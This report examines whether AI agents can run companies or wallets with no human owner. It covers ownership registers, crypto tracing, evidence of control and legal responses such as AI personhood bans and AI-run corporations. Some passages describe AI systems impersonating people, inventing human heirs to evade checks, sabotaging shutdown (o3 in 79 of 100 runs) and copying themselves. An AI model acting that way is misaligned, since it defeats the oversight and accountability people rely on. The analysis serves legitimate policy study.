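Published figures are scarce. Tax Justice Network's *EU court returns EU to dark ages of dirty money* cites a 2020 analysis by investigative journalists which found that nearly a third of companies on Luxembourg's register listed fictitious owners. The figure measures false reporting, not failed searches, since an investigator with bank records might have found many of the real owners. It is still a good reason not to treat a name on a register as proof of ownership.

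Knobel's article on the September 2026 ruling argues that most registers of beneficial owners work poorly, even the free public one in the United Kingdom. Knobel partly blames weak enforcement, but mainly a lack of incentives to report honestly. People tell a land registry the truth because registration protects their title to the property. But they can control a company, vote its shares and receive its dividends without being on a register of beneficial owners, so an honest entry brings them no advantage.

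Some companies can also truthfully report that nobody reaches the threshold. Five siblings who hold 20% each are all below 25%, and so are five strangers whom one person has paid to hold the shares. Knobel thinks the authorities should treat companies that claim to have no beneficial owner as high-risk and identify all their shareholders. From 2027 the EU statements could be used to count such companies, but the count would include companies owned by large families, companies with hidden owners and perhaps a few that really have nobody behind them.

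Tax authorities can also look into people who leave a company. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* describes a tax authority that wrote to some people who were no longer listed as beneficial owners, in case they had sold shares and owed tax. A programmer who withdrew from the translation company could get a similar letter if the register had listed them as a beneficial owner.

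### Following and freezing the money

A bank can see who opened an account, who may sign for it, and where its payments come from and go. If the bank becomes suspicious or receives a court order, it can freeze the account. Under the EU regulation, a bank that has tried every means and found no beneficial owner must record this and identify the company's senior managers. If asking them for proof of identity might reveal the bank's suspicions, it must instead record the steps it has already taken.

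Cryptocurrency exchanges that hold customers' coins can see and freeze much the same things. The EU regulation treats them as financial institutions and bans them from offering anonymous accounts. The ban doesn't cover firms that supply wallet software but have no access to the wallets. CryptoSlate notes that EU exchanges must assess the risks of transfers to and from such wallets, but an assessment can give an exchange reason to be cautious without identifying who controls the wallet.

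Blockchain analysts use the public ledger to follow coins from address to address. They look for signs that one party controls several addresses, such as a single payment that draws on all of them. When the trail reaches an exchange, investigators can ask it for the customer's name. In the translation agent's case, they might find that its first coins came from the programmer's exchange account and that its rent goes to the hosting firm. If the programmer never took any money out, they could trace the coins no further.

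Finding the coins is easier than seizing them. Hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and most of the coins stayed in a wallet that anyone could see on the ledger. The US Department of Justice recovered more than 94,000 of them in 2022, after investigators decrypted a file in a suspect's online storage account and found the private keys. Investigators could get the translation agent's key in the same way, because it is in a file on a rented server. If the agent had generated its key inside a sealed processor, there would be no such file.

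Stablecoin issuers can freeze the tokens at an address without knowing who controls it, and Wu reports that agents mostly pay in stablecoins because their prices are predictable. Wu also describes an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute in which 36 language models made financial decisions in 9,000 scenarios. They chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time. The institute promotes bitcoin, and the decisions were hypothetical, but an agent that made the same choices would keep most of its wealth in bitcoin, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

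### Whether beneficial ownership could become obsolete

Knobel argues that AI could make the concept of beneficial ownership increasingly obsolete. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) sets out the argument as a series of cases in which people gradually disappear from a shoe business:

1. An artisan sells shoes without a company.
2. The artisan forms a company and openly owns it.
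3. A second company owns the first, so the legal owner is no longer a person.
4. The owner hides behind layers of offshore companies, trusts and corporate directors.
5. AI designs the hiding scheme and forges the identities, but a person still takes the profit.
6. AI forms and runs the company, and no person is involved.

Knobel imagines someone asking an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the design by selling it, so it buys a ready-made company and impersonates a person to open a bank account. Whoever asked for the design may know nothing about the business.

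The first four cases are familiar, and Mezhyhirya is an example of the fourth. The sixth is hypothetical. Knobel suggests that companies without humans may already exist and that perhaps nobody is checking, but gives no example. Investigators have reason to look for such a company because secrecy would make it hard to notice, though that isn't evidence that one exists.

Putting an AI system in control of a company also isn't enough to keep investigators from identifying an owner. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company who is the beneficial owner* (2025), an earlier article by Knobel, considers a founder with no technical knowledge who pays for an AI system and lets it make every decision. Knobel doubts that the founder could count as an owner on the basis of control. But ownership and control are alternative tests under the EU regulation, so a founder who gives up control but keeps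 the shares is still a beneficial owner.

The earlier article discusses companies that own each other, like the pair in Bayern's second method. In Knobel's example, a man called John sets up two companies and transfers his shares in one to the other. No human appears in the chain of ownership, but John still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts, so investigators can identify him because he controls the companies. If software took over those tasks and John could no longer overrule it, investigators using the same approach would find a program instead of a person.

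Knobel proposes counting anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia already considers rights such as dividends, and the EU's 25% test includes rights to a share of profits. Such tests could cover a founder who leaves an American LLC but keeps a claim on its distributions. A broader test could also catch a developer who takes the agent's profit as inflated server rent, if investigators can see the company's payments as well as its share register.

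The proposal works less well for an agent that spends everything it earns to keep itself running. Such an agent regularly pays an ordinary hosting firm and gives its programmer nothing. If any financial benefit made someone an owner, investigators would trace the agent to the hosting firm's shareholders, who may never have heard of it.

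## What evidence would show that no person is in control

Suppose investigators trace two years of the translation agent's payments and find that customers pay the agent, the agent pays its hosting firm and model supplier, and nothing goes to the programmer. The programmer may have destroyed the only human copy of the key and have no other way to regain access, or may have kept a copy and be waiting until the wallet is worth emptying. The payment records would be the same in both cases, and a search for an owner would find nobody in either.

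A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a system is ownerless, because a search could also fail if somebody had paid for good advice on hiding. More searching strengthens the evidence only if it would probably have exposed a hidden person. Examining bank records and the programmer's own devices might do that, but spending a week on a company register wouldn't.

Control is also much easier to prove than its absence. The programmer could prove control in a minute by signing a message with the key, but they can't prove the opposite this way, because a person who never uses a power looks the same as a person who doesn't have it. Good evidence that a system has no owner has to show that the power doesn't exist, or that a hidden owner would have lost so much by not using it that they would have revealed themselves.

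### Filings and money

A company filing records what someone told a registrar. It can identify who has title and give investigators a person to question, but that person may be a nominee. An operating agreement like the one in Bayern's zero-member LLC would be good evidence that nobody has the legal right to direct the company, but it wouldn't show whether the founder had kept a password.

Tracing the first funds usually identifies only whoever started the system. Later deposits are even weaker evidence of control, because anyone who knows a wallet's address can pay into it. Suzuki warns that a stranger could keep a harmful agent running this way. Such a donor might have no power over the agent.

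Regular payments from the agent's wallet to a person, or to a firm they own, are good evidence that the person benefits. A lack of such payments is much weaker evidence that nobody does, since an owner can let money build up in the wallet. They can also profit without touching the wallet, for example by holding a coin whose price rises with the agent's fame.

Some payment systems could produce direct evidence that an agent is acting for someone. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes that a user sign a mandate in advance, such as permission to buy up to three units of an item at $100 each from a named seller by a certain date. The agent attaches the mandate to its payment, and a smart contract rejects anything outside the limits. Acharya assessed the design only by argument, but a signed mandate would clearly link a payment to whoever holds the user's key. A missing mandate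 would be weak evidence that no person is in control, because a hidden owner would choose a wallet that didn't require one.

### Timing and style of activity

The timing of an AI agent's actions can help show whether a person is directing it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to look for human influence on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at set intervals of four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, and that a person telling it to post would disrupt the pattern.

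Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give about 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 hours have the same average but give about 1.4. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between.

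Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the method's error rate is unknown. It probably misses many agents that run unattended. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts at random only one time in five would score about 0.9. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it woke. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour outage, but the paper contradicts itself on whether the human-influenced or the autonomous accounts returned first.

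Regular timing also doesn't rule out human control. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to one person running a script, although the comments vary enough that there could have been several operators. In either case, the accounts were almost certainly automated and directed by someone.

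Technical traces have the same limitation. They can establish that software is acting, but not who gave it its instructions. Fayolle and Laperdrix (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six AI agents to test websites and could distinguish all of them from humans, and from one another, by their network and browser details. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies an agent's language model from its behaviour on a web page. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that simple scripts can pose as AI agents by using the same tools. On the blockchain, *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) measured how often automated addresses traded and what fees they paid, but could infer their purpose only indirectly.

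### Sealed keys and genuine outputs

Attestation is the best evidence of who can sign payments, but not of who directs the program. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can certify that a program ran correctly and fetched data from a particular website, but not that the data is true. If the translation agent read its instructions from a web page every morning, whoever edited the page would direct the agent, and the attestation would still be valid.

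The person who runs an agent's host machine can also influence the agent without altering it. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, argue that an agent's autonomy is "nominal rather than real" if the host can override or impersonate it. They built a system that attaches a proof to each of the agent's outputs. For a language model on another company's computers, the proof is a notarised record of the encrypted connection, which lets outsiders check what the model replied. They tested this with a trading agent that took about six seconds to make and prove each decision.

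Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the host can still delay, suppress or select the outputs. If the host asks the agent ten times whether to buy a certain coin, gets nine refusals and one yes, and publishes only the yes, then the host has made the decision, even though the proof that the agent produced that answer is genuine.

Suzuki's experiment, in which an agent's neural network is calculated from its private key, gives the clearest account of what cryptography can prove about who acts. Each accepted step carries a proof that the network is unchanged and a signature made with the agent's key. The signature shows that somebody or something with the key authorised the step, but Suzuki writes that the record "does not identify a human operator or physical host". The operator had the key in readable form and could have signed as the agent at any time. Investigators therefore need other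 evidence to link the key to a person or to rule out a person's involvement.

### Update and recovery powers

Evidence about who can change a system is more useful than evidence about who has changed it. On 2 August 2026 Suzuki permanently gave up the power to alter the experiment's programs on the Solana blockchain. Outsiders can rarely confirm that a power no longer exists, but in this case anyone can check the public ledger.

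Suzuki, the operator, could still stop the agent by doing nothing. The agent could continue only if Solana kept running, its account had funds, a computer produced the proofs, and a designated key signed the data for each step. Suzuki ran that computer and held that key.

To show that nobody can intervene, an investigator would need a full list of the powers that would let someone do so. For the translation agent, these would include the server login, the email address that can reset it, the ability to renew the web address, and any backup copies. Recovery powers are easy to miss because they leave no trace until somebody uses them.

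### Server logs

A server's log can show who connected to it and what they did. A recent login from the programmer's home would be strong evidence that the programmer still has access. A complete log with no human logins would be good evidence that nobody intervened through that server, but someone might still be able to.

The log also has to be reliable. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records an AI agent's actions and calculates a short fingerprint of the whole log. Changing an old entry changes the fingerprint, so the agent can't secretly rewrite its history. Zhang says the system doesn't protect against a person with root access, meaning full administrative control of the computer. A hidden owner may well have that access, and could then stop the recorder, edit the entries and calculate a new fingerprint.

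Outsiders could make this harder by keeping dated copies of the fingerprint, since a rewritten log would no longer match them. Zhang also suggests running the recorder inside a TEE. Neither precaution would reveal a person who influenced the agent through a route the recorder didn't cover, such as the web page in the earlier example.

### A lawful attempt to take control

A direct test could be more informative than years of observation. A court could order the programmer to transfer the wallet's contents, change the agent's instructions or shut the agent down while an independent expert watches. If the programmer succeeds, they have control. If they fail, they may have lost access or may be pretending they have, so failure is stronger evidence when they face a serious penalty for lying.

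The test is harder if nobody knows who the owner might be. The authorities could announce that the hosting firm will disconnect the server in 30 days, which would give a hidden owner a reason to log in, move the money or send a lawyer. If nobody reacted, that would be some evidence that no person is in control. But a hidden owner might prefer to lose the money rather than come forward, just as Ooki DAO's members had a strong reason to stay out of court.

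A reaction to the announcement would be ambiguous too. If the agent's money moved to a new wallet the next day, the owner might have moved it, or the agent might have read the announcement and moved it itself. Investigators would need the server log, or an attestation only the program could sign, to tell who moved it.

If the firm disconnected the server and the agent never ran again, the firm had the power to stop it, even if nobody had been directing it.

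### Combining clues with Bayes' rule

None of these clues is conclusive, so investigators would have to combine several. Bayes' rule gives the way to do this:

odds after a clue = odds before it × (chance of the clue if the system is ownerless ÷ chance of the clue if a person is hiding)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 suspicious structures is ownerless and the rest have a hidden owner. Suppose also that a clue appears in 80% of ownerless structures and 4% of the others, or 20 times as often in the ownerless ones. The table starts with a million suspicious structures and shows how many remain after each of three independent clues of this strength.

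| Clues found | Ownerless | Hidden owner | Chance that the system is ownerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 800 | 39,960 | 2% |
| Two | 640 | 1,598 | 29% |
| Three | 512 | 64 | 89% |

One strong clue raises the chance that no person is in control to only about 2%. Systems with hidden owners are so much more common that even the small share showing the clue outnumbers ownerless systems by about 50 to 1.

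The starting figure is an assumption, since nobody has counted ownerless systems. If only 1 in 100,000 suspicious structures were ownerless, the same three clues would put the probability that a structure is ownerless at about 7%. Work by Grigor and colleagues gives some reason to assume a low starting figure. They compared seven platforms for "autonomous" agents and found that none made its agents fully independent of the host. On four, the operator controlled what the agents did.

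The 89% also depends on the clues being independent, meaning that hidden owners who show one clue are no more likely than other hidden owners to show the next. This is rarely true, because one cautious person can produce all the clues. A programmer who seals the key to reassure customers may also avoid withdrawals and logins to make the system look autonomous. Suppose half of the hidden owners who show the first clue also show the second, and half of those show the third. The second and third clues are then each only 1.6 times as likely with an ownerless system as with a hidden owner, and the probability that a system showing all three is ownerless falls to about 5%.

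Clues that look separate can also come from one source, so ten articles that quote the same founder count as one piece of evidence. Suzuki's system requires the agent and its data supplier to use different keys, but Suzuki calls this "key-distinctness, not independence" because one operator may hold both keys.

Li found almost no relationship between an account's timing, the promotional language in its posts and its owner's profile characteristics, and concluded that each captured a different aspect of an agent's behaviour. That finding doesn't justify treating them as independent evidence in Bayes' rule. Multiplying their likelihood ratios requires them to be independent among accounts that a person controls, and also among accounts that no person controls. If irregular timing and promotional language were both good signs that a person was in control, they would tend to appear in the same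 accounts, because the person would be causing both. Since they don't, at least one of them is probably a poor sign.

### People who pass off their own acts as an AI's

Some of the apparent evidence for autonomous AI comes from people pretending to be AI. On 1 February 2026, a few days after Moltbook opened, Jack Clark's *Import AI 443* described the conversation there as "derived from and driven by AI agents, rather than people". Clark works at Anthropic and follows AI research closely, so his mistake suggests that others could easily make it too.

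According to Li, the security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 each. The forum had also left its database open, and the news site 404 Media reported that this let people post as any agent. The LessWrong post *humans can post on moltbook* links to a short program that lets people post without an agent, and estimates that people wrote about two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts.

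Moltbook tried to check that its users were AI agents. According to the instructions reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an account had five minutes to solve a garbled arithmetic problem. A person could solve it with a calculator or by asking a chatbot. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past the check to run large spam campaigns.

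The posts that attracted the most attention were probably among the least autonomous. Li traced six popular themes, including AI consciousness, hostility to humans and a mock religion called Crustafarianism, and none began with an account that looked clearly autonomous. The weaknesses of the timing method apply here too, but Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, separately found that several widely shared screenshots traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

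Stewart told Fortune (2026) that the forum probably contained human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that people had chosen. The third kind is the hardest to classify. *When Agents Talk* explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A person can therefore steer an agent for months without writing a post. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s description of the result as "more puppetry than autonomy". That description fits an agent with detailed instructions better than one whose owner let it choose its own topics.

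People can profit from this deception because an apparently independent agent attracts attention. One meme coin linked to Moltbook rose by 1,800%. Grigor and colleagues write that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, but cite only posts on X. An owner facing a lawsuit could also benefit from blaming the agent for something the owner did.

### An AI system with an invented owner

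An AI system could also pretend to have an owner. In Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a fictional standard requires every agent to have a human owner and heir. As its last move, an agent sets up an empty DAO to act as its official guardian. It buys proof-of-humanity credentials on the grey market, hires people to pass biometric checks, and registers its own new wallet as a human heir's. When the real owner dies, or the agent arranges a false record of their death, the standard transfers the agent to this fake heir. An official in the story finds every document in order but reports being unable to arrange a meeting with the owner.

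Hu and Fangting conclude that stricter identity checks won't end attempts to evade them. Each new check gives verified people more authority, which makes a false identity more valuable. Human owners already commonly use fake documents and hired nominees, so a real AI agent could copy their methods.

A named owner doesn't prove that a person is in control, because the system may have invented the owner or hired someone to act as one. Trying to meet the owner would expose an invented person, but a hired one could attend the meeting, perhaps without knowing that a program sends the instructions.

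A court could ask the supposed owner to prove their control. A small task, such as changing the price of a translation, would be a poor test, because someone hired to pose as the owner could pass the request on to the AI system, which would have a reason to comply. A better test would be to transfer the whole balance to the court. A person who did so would probably be in control, but a refusal would prove little, since a real owner might also refuse to give up the money.

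For now, a company with perfect paperwork and an owner nobody can meet is far more likely to be controlled by a person than by an AI system. There are well-documented cases of people posing as AI systems, but an AI system inventing a human owner is still hypothetical.

### Control by degree and over time

An owner who could step in but never does is still in control, but one who has lost the only key to a wallet can't spend its contents. Either owner might leave the agent alone for years, so a lack of intervention isn't enough to show that no person is in control.

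Control can also change several times. Suppose the translation agent's programmer loses their spare key in March but can still log in to the server and copy the key from its file. In June they lose the login as well, and only the hosting firm can stop the agent. In October they find an old backup of the key and can spend the money again. A thorough investigation in August might correctly conclude that the programmer had no control, but that would no longer be true by November.

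Control also depends on how many people must cooperate to stop the agent and how long they need. Someone who can stop it alone in a minute has more control than one of three keyholders who must agree. People who could stop it only by persuading many hosting firms in different countries have even less. They have some collective power, but calling any of them the owner would be misleading.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body test an agent and certify that it behaves at a particular level of autonomy "and no higher". Developers who want such a certificate have a reason to reveal their controls over the agent. A claim that an agent has no owner would instead require proof that it has at least a certain degree of independence, and its maker would have a reason to hide any remaining controls. Developers would have to renew the proposed certificate whenever the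 agent or its environment changed, and a finding that nobody controls an agent should expire under the same conditions.

### A graded standard of proof

The scale below is this report's own synthesis, and courts and investigators do not use it. It applies the four questions from the translation example to a claim that nobody controls a system.

| Grade | Who supplied the first money and instructions? | Who can sign payments? | Who receives the profit? | Who can change or stop the system? |
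|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claimed** | The promoters say the founder has left | They say only the software has the key | They say nobody profits | They say nobody can intervene |
| **Unrefuted** | Outsiders trace the first funds and find no later link to the founder | A year of payments shows no sign of a human signer | Tracing finds payments only to apparent suppliers | A year of logs shows no human intervention |
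| **Supported** | The founder answers questions and hands over their records | Attestation and a code review rule out a spare key | An auditor checks the suppliers' owners and prices, and who holds any linked coin | Outsiders confirm that the founder gave up every known update and recovery power |
| **Established** | Independent records confirm the founder's account | The founder also fails to move the money in a supervised test, with a penalty for pretending | Investigators with access to bank and exchange records find no beneficiary | The founder, hosts and suppliers all try to change or stop the system, and fail |

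The overall grade is the lowest one in any column, because a single hidden means of control can be enough. For example, tee_hee_he's makers produced good evidence about its wallet key but could cut its power, so a claim that nobody could stop it would be false. Even the top grade covers only control and benefit, not whether a court would recognise somebody's title to the assets.

An agent on a single rented server can't reach the top grade, because its host can always disconnect it. A system could reach that grade only after the people best placed to stop it had tried and failed, so authorities that want to intervene while they still can would have to act on weaker evidence.

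## Whether the law should recognise, forbid or assign an owner to such systems

Lawmakers can decide who should answer for the harm an AI system does without proof that nobody controls it. They could recognise the system as a limited kind of legal person, so that its victims can sue it. They could declare that AI can never be a legal person, so that only people and their organisations are responsible. Or they could require every such system to have a human owner on record. Idaho and Utah have already banned AI personhood, while the other two options are still proposals.

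### Limited legal personality

*Self-Sovereign Agent* presents a practical case for recognition that doesn't depend on whether AI systems deserve rights. A court that orders compensation or an audit needs someone to direct the order to, preferably someone with assets. Qu and colleagues therefore discuss an "instrumental" legal personality for self-sovereign agents. Victims could sue the agent, and a court could fine it or order it to stop an activity. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside in advance to pay claims.

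Suppose the translation agent gets the dose wrong on a medicine label and a clinic loses $50,000. At present the clinic would have to look for the programmer or sue the programmer's company. If the agent had limited legal personality, the clinic could sue it and collect from a $10,000 bond and whatever was in the agent's wallet.

Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion from existing company law in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (*Science*, 2023). Writing for a general audience on SmartCompany, they start, as Bayern did, from the LLC with no human member. They see this as a way to control AI systems, because putting a system inside a legal entity creates "targets for legal action".

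They also want developers to train AI agents in the letter and spirit of the law, and to use other language models to monitor and reward them. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* quotes them as saying there is "too much innovation and money at stake" to rely on a halt to AI development. The training would help only with agents whose makers cooperate, since a programmer who builds an agent on an open-weight model can leave it out.

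The main objection to legal personality is that it could become a liability shield. A programmer could release a risky agent, take its profits, and leave victims able to sue only the agent, whose wallet would be empty. Qu and colleagues raise this problem and answer that personality should make the agent an additional defendant without releasing anyone else from liability. Courts could freeze or seize the agent's funds, and anyone who materially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from it would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. If the bond paid the clinic $10,000 and the wallet $2,000, the clinic could still pursue the programmer for the remaining $38,000.

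This works well when there is a programmer to pursue. When there isn't, the clinic gets at most $12,000, and it gets the $2,000 only if the court can reach it. The bond is more dependable because a bank or insurer holds it. But an agent that nobody controls would post a bond only if its maker had programmed it to or its suppliers refused to serve it without one.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, objects that punishing an AI system is impractical. If a court bans one instance of a model, the user can open a new chat, while banning the whole model also punishes every instance that did nothing wrong. This objection is stronger against criminal penalties than against the bond that Qu and colleagues describe, which compensates the clinic whether or not losing the money deters the agent.

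### Bans on AI personhood

An Idaho law from 2022 denies personhood to artificial intelligence, and a Utah law from 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment.

A more ambitious bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, defines AI broadly, as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". According to the legislature's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability. Meeker's *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* adds that the bill would rule out "any form of legal personhood" and define when a parent company, manufacturer or developer may be liable.

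The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told Fox News that the aim is to keep humans in control. Claggett argues that as AI systems begin to act more like people, the law must draw a clear line between a person and a program.

Claggett introduced the bill on 23 September 2025. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* lists committee hearings that October and November. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* showed the bill still in committee in April 2026. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

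A simple ban on AI personhood hardly affects the use of a zero-member LLC to hold assets, because the legal person is the company, not the software. An Idaho judge could agree that AI is not a person and still enforce the company's contracts.

Ohio's ban on leadership positions would come closer to blocking it. The ban would presumably stop ClawBank from naming Manfred as manager of Aineko LLC. But Bayern's method requires only an operating agreement that defers to the software, not a named manager. A judge would have to decide whether that counts as leadership. Even if it did, a founder could avoid the ban by forming the company in another state. A rule covering every company that does business in Ohio would be harder to avoid.

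The ban on owning property would make even less difference to a sealed wallet, since the program controls its coins but never had legal title to them.

These laws could still be useful against people, because a developer in Ohio could not tell a court that the AI system was the responsible party. American courts seem unlikely to accept that argument anyway. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed product liability claims against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

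Gervais and Nay object to treating AI systems as legally inferior because governments would lose a way of tracking and influencing them. Supporters of a ban could reply that governments can track an AI system through its owner, but that works only if it has an owner the authorities can identify.

### A company owned by people and run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its founders would have to disclose who owned it, and a change of owner would take effect only after somebody recorded it publicly.

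The A-corp is meant to solve two problems of identity. One, the problem of "thin" identity, is how to connect what an AI system does to a human. In one example, someone lets an AI assistant improve their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

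"Thick" identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, it would miss the person who could most easily have prevented the killings. In the internet example, however, it isn't clear whether the employee corresponds to the model, a single copy of it, or the whole group.

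Digital keys would solve the thin problem. The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One copy might read the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Before accepting an order, a seller would check the permission against a public registry. Every signed action would leave a record traceable to the company and its owners. The A-corp would be bound by anything signed with its credentials and could not blame a subordinate AI system.

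The solution to the thick problem relies on incentives:

1. An AI agent needs money and computing to pursue almost any goal.
2. It can lawfully hold them only through an A-corp.
3. Fines and damages reduce the A-corp's assets, so breaking the law makes the agent's goals harder to achieve.
4. The AI manager therefore shares full control only with systems it expects to have the same goals, and gives the rest narrow permissions.
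5. A-corps that share control carelessly lose their money and close. Those that survive behave like single agents with consistent goals.

A court could then penalise the A-corp without working out how many agents were inside it. Arbel and colleagues think this would also discourage unauthorised copying. A copy outside the A-corp would have no lawful way to hold money, and firms that sell computing would prefer customers whose contracts a court would enforce. A copy inside would have to share the A-corp's existing assets.

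The incentive is weak if an A-corp has little to lose. Suppose one with $500 could make $2,000 from a fraud, with a 50% chance of getting caught. If caught, it must give back the $2,000 and pay $5,000 in damages, but it has only $500 to pay them with. On average the fraud earns it $750. If it had $5,000, the same fraud would cost it an average of $1,500. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners, though they note that courts can already make owners pay if they gave the company too little capital. Requiring a minimum level of capital or insurance would deal with the problem more directly.

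The AI manager also has less reason to protect the company's money if the owner can withdraw all the profits. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let the AI system use some of the company's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. The argument rests on economic reasoning, since nobody has tested an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. This is evidence that some models will act to keep running, but it doesn't show that they would respond to a fine.

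LoPucki's argument that such companies would move to the loosest regulator applies to A-corps too. Arbel and colleagues reply that a country could require A-corp registration for any AI agent using its markets or computing, wherever the company was formed.

They accept that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because people who want anonymity would stay out. They would eventually require AI agents that act in public to register, and businesses to check the agents' credentials, much as banks check their customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. But people buying things for themselves would need no credentials, so an AI agent could avoid the check by posing as a human customer. To prevent this, sellers would have to verify everyone, which is a much larger burden than the proposal suggests.

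### An heir for every agent

An A-corp's shares could still pass to an heir who knows nothing about the company. ERC-42424, a fictional standard by Hu and Fangting, requires every agent to have a human owner and heir, and builds inheritance into the software. Once a registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property. ERC-42424 extends a real draft standard, ERC-7878, that lets people leave blockchain tokens to an heir.

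Hu and Fangting then describe ways their own design could be abused. Criminals could bribe witnesses to report a living owner's death and take over that person's agents. Someone who held a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep collecting the income. Worst of all, automatic inheritance could give someone a reason to murder the owner of a valuable agent.

The proposed remedies are to require several independent witnesses and a waiting period in which the supposedly dead person can object. These make false reports harder but do nothing to prevent real murders, and the agent could still invent a human heir. More fundamentally, compliance is voluntary on a public blockchain, so a programmer who wants an agent to be ownerless can leave the inheritance functions out of its code. The standard would mainly help conscientious owners, who were already the least likely to abandon an agent.

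### When an AI system hires people for a crime

A registered owner can pay damages without being guilty of a crime. Krook considers AI agents that hire people through platforms such as Upwork or RentaHuman and divide a crime into tasks that look harmless. One RentaHuman advertisement asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club. A person who accepts such an errand cannot know whether it is part of a larger plan.

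English law calls a person who unknowingly carries out somebody else's crime an "innocent agent" and holds the planner responsible. Krook gives the example of *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. He was guilty of murder and she was not. If an AI system had planned the killing, the law could not find the planner guilty, because software cannot have criminal intent.

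Krook asks whether the user, the AI system, the developer and the hired person would each be liable in five scenarios. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately orders the crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent. The other nine are no.

The gap in the law is smaller than the count implies. Five of the nine are for the AI system itself, which current law never holds liable. Krook also counts an unknown user as not liable, but someone who orders a crime anonymously is guilty even if the police never find them. The gap that remains is for crimes that no human intended. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with the help of people who may not realise what they are building.

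To fill the gap, Krook proposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge. Krook models users' liability on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous responsible for the harm it does. Krook would apply strict liability to the hired people as well. That is hard to justify, since someone paid $20 to carry a sealed box knows far less about the risk than the user or developer. Krook also warns that if the user is unknown, the hired people may be the only ones the police can identify, and there will be pressure to blame them. Strict liability could increase that pressure. A fairer option, which Krook also suggests, is a duty to make reasonable checks before doing something suspicious, such as accepting a very large transfer of money.

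### Making developers liable

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As of 4 December 2026 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The draft would help most when an agent has outlived the person who deployed it. If the translation agent's programmer had died and the agent then began to cheat customers, the customers might be able to sue the company that made its language model. They wouldn't have to prove who controlled the agent, and the company would probably have enough money to pay.

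Liability is less clear if the programmer ordered the fraud, because the programmer, rather than the model's developer, then arguably intended the model's action. Krook expects developers to argue that a user who deliberately bypassed their safeguards broke the chain of responsibility, and would allow this defence only when the bypass was sophisticated. An agent might also run on an open-weight model that a stranger had retrained, or switch between models from several companies. Each developer could then blame the harm on another's work.

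### If the deployer is dead, unknown or abroad

The table compares what each approach would offer the victims of an AI system whose deployer they can't easily sue.

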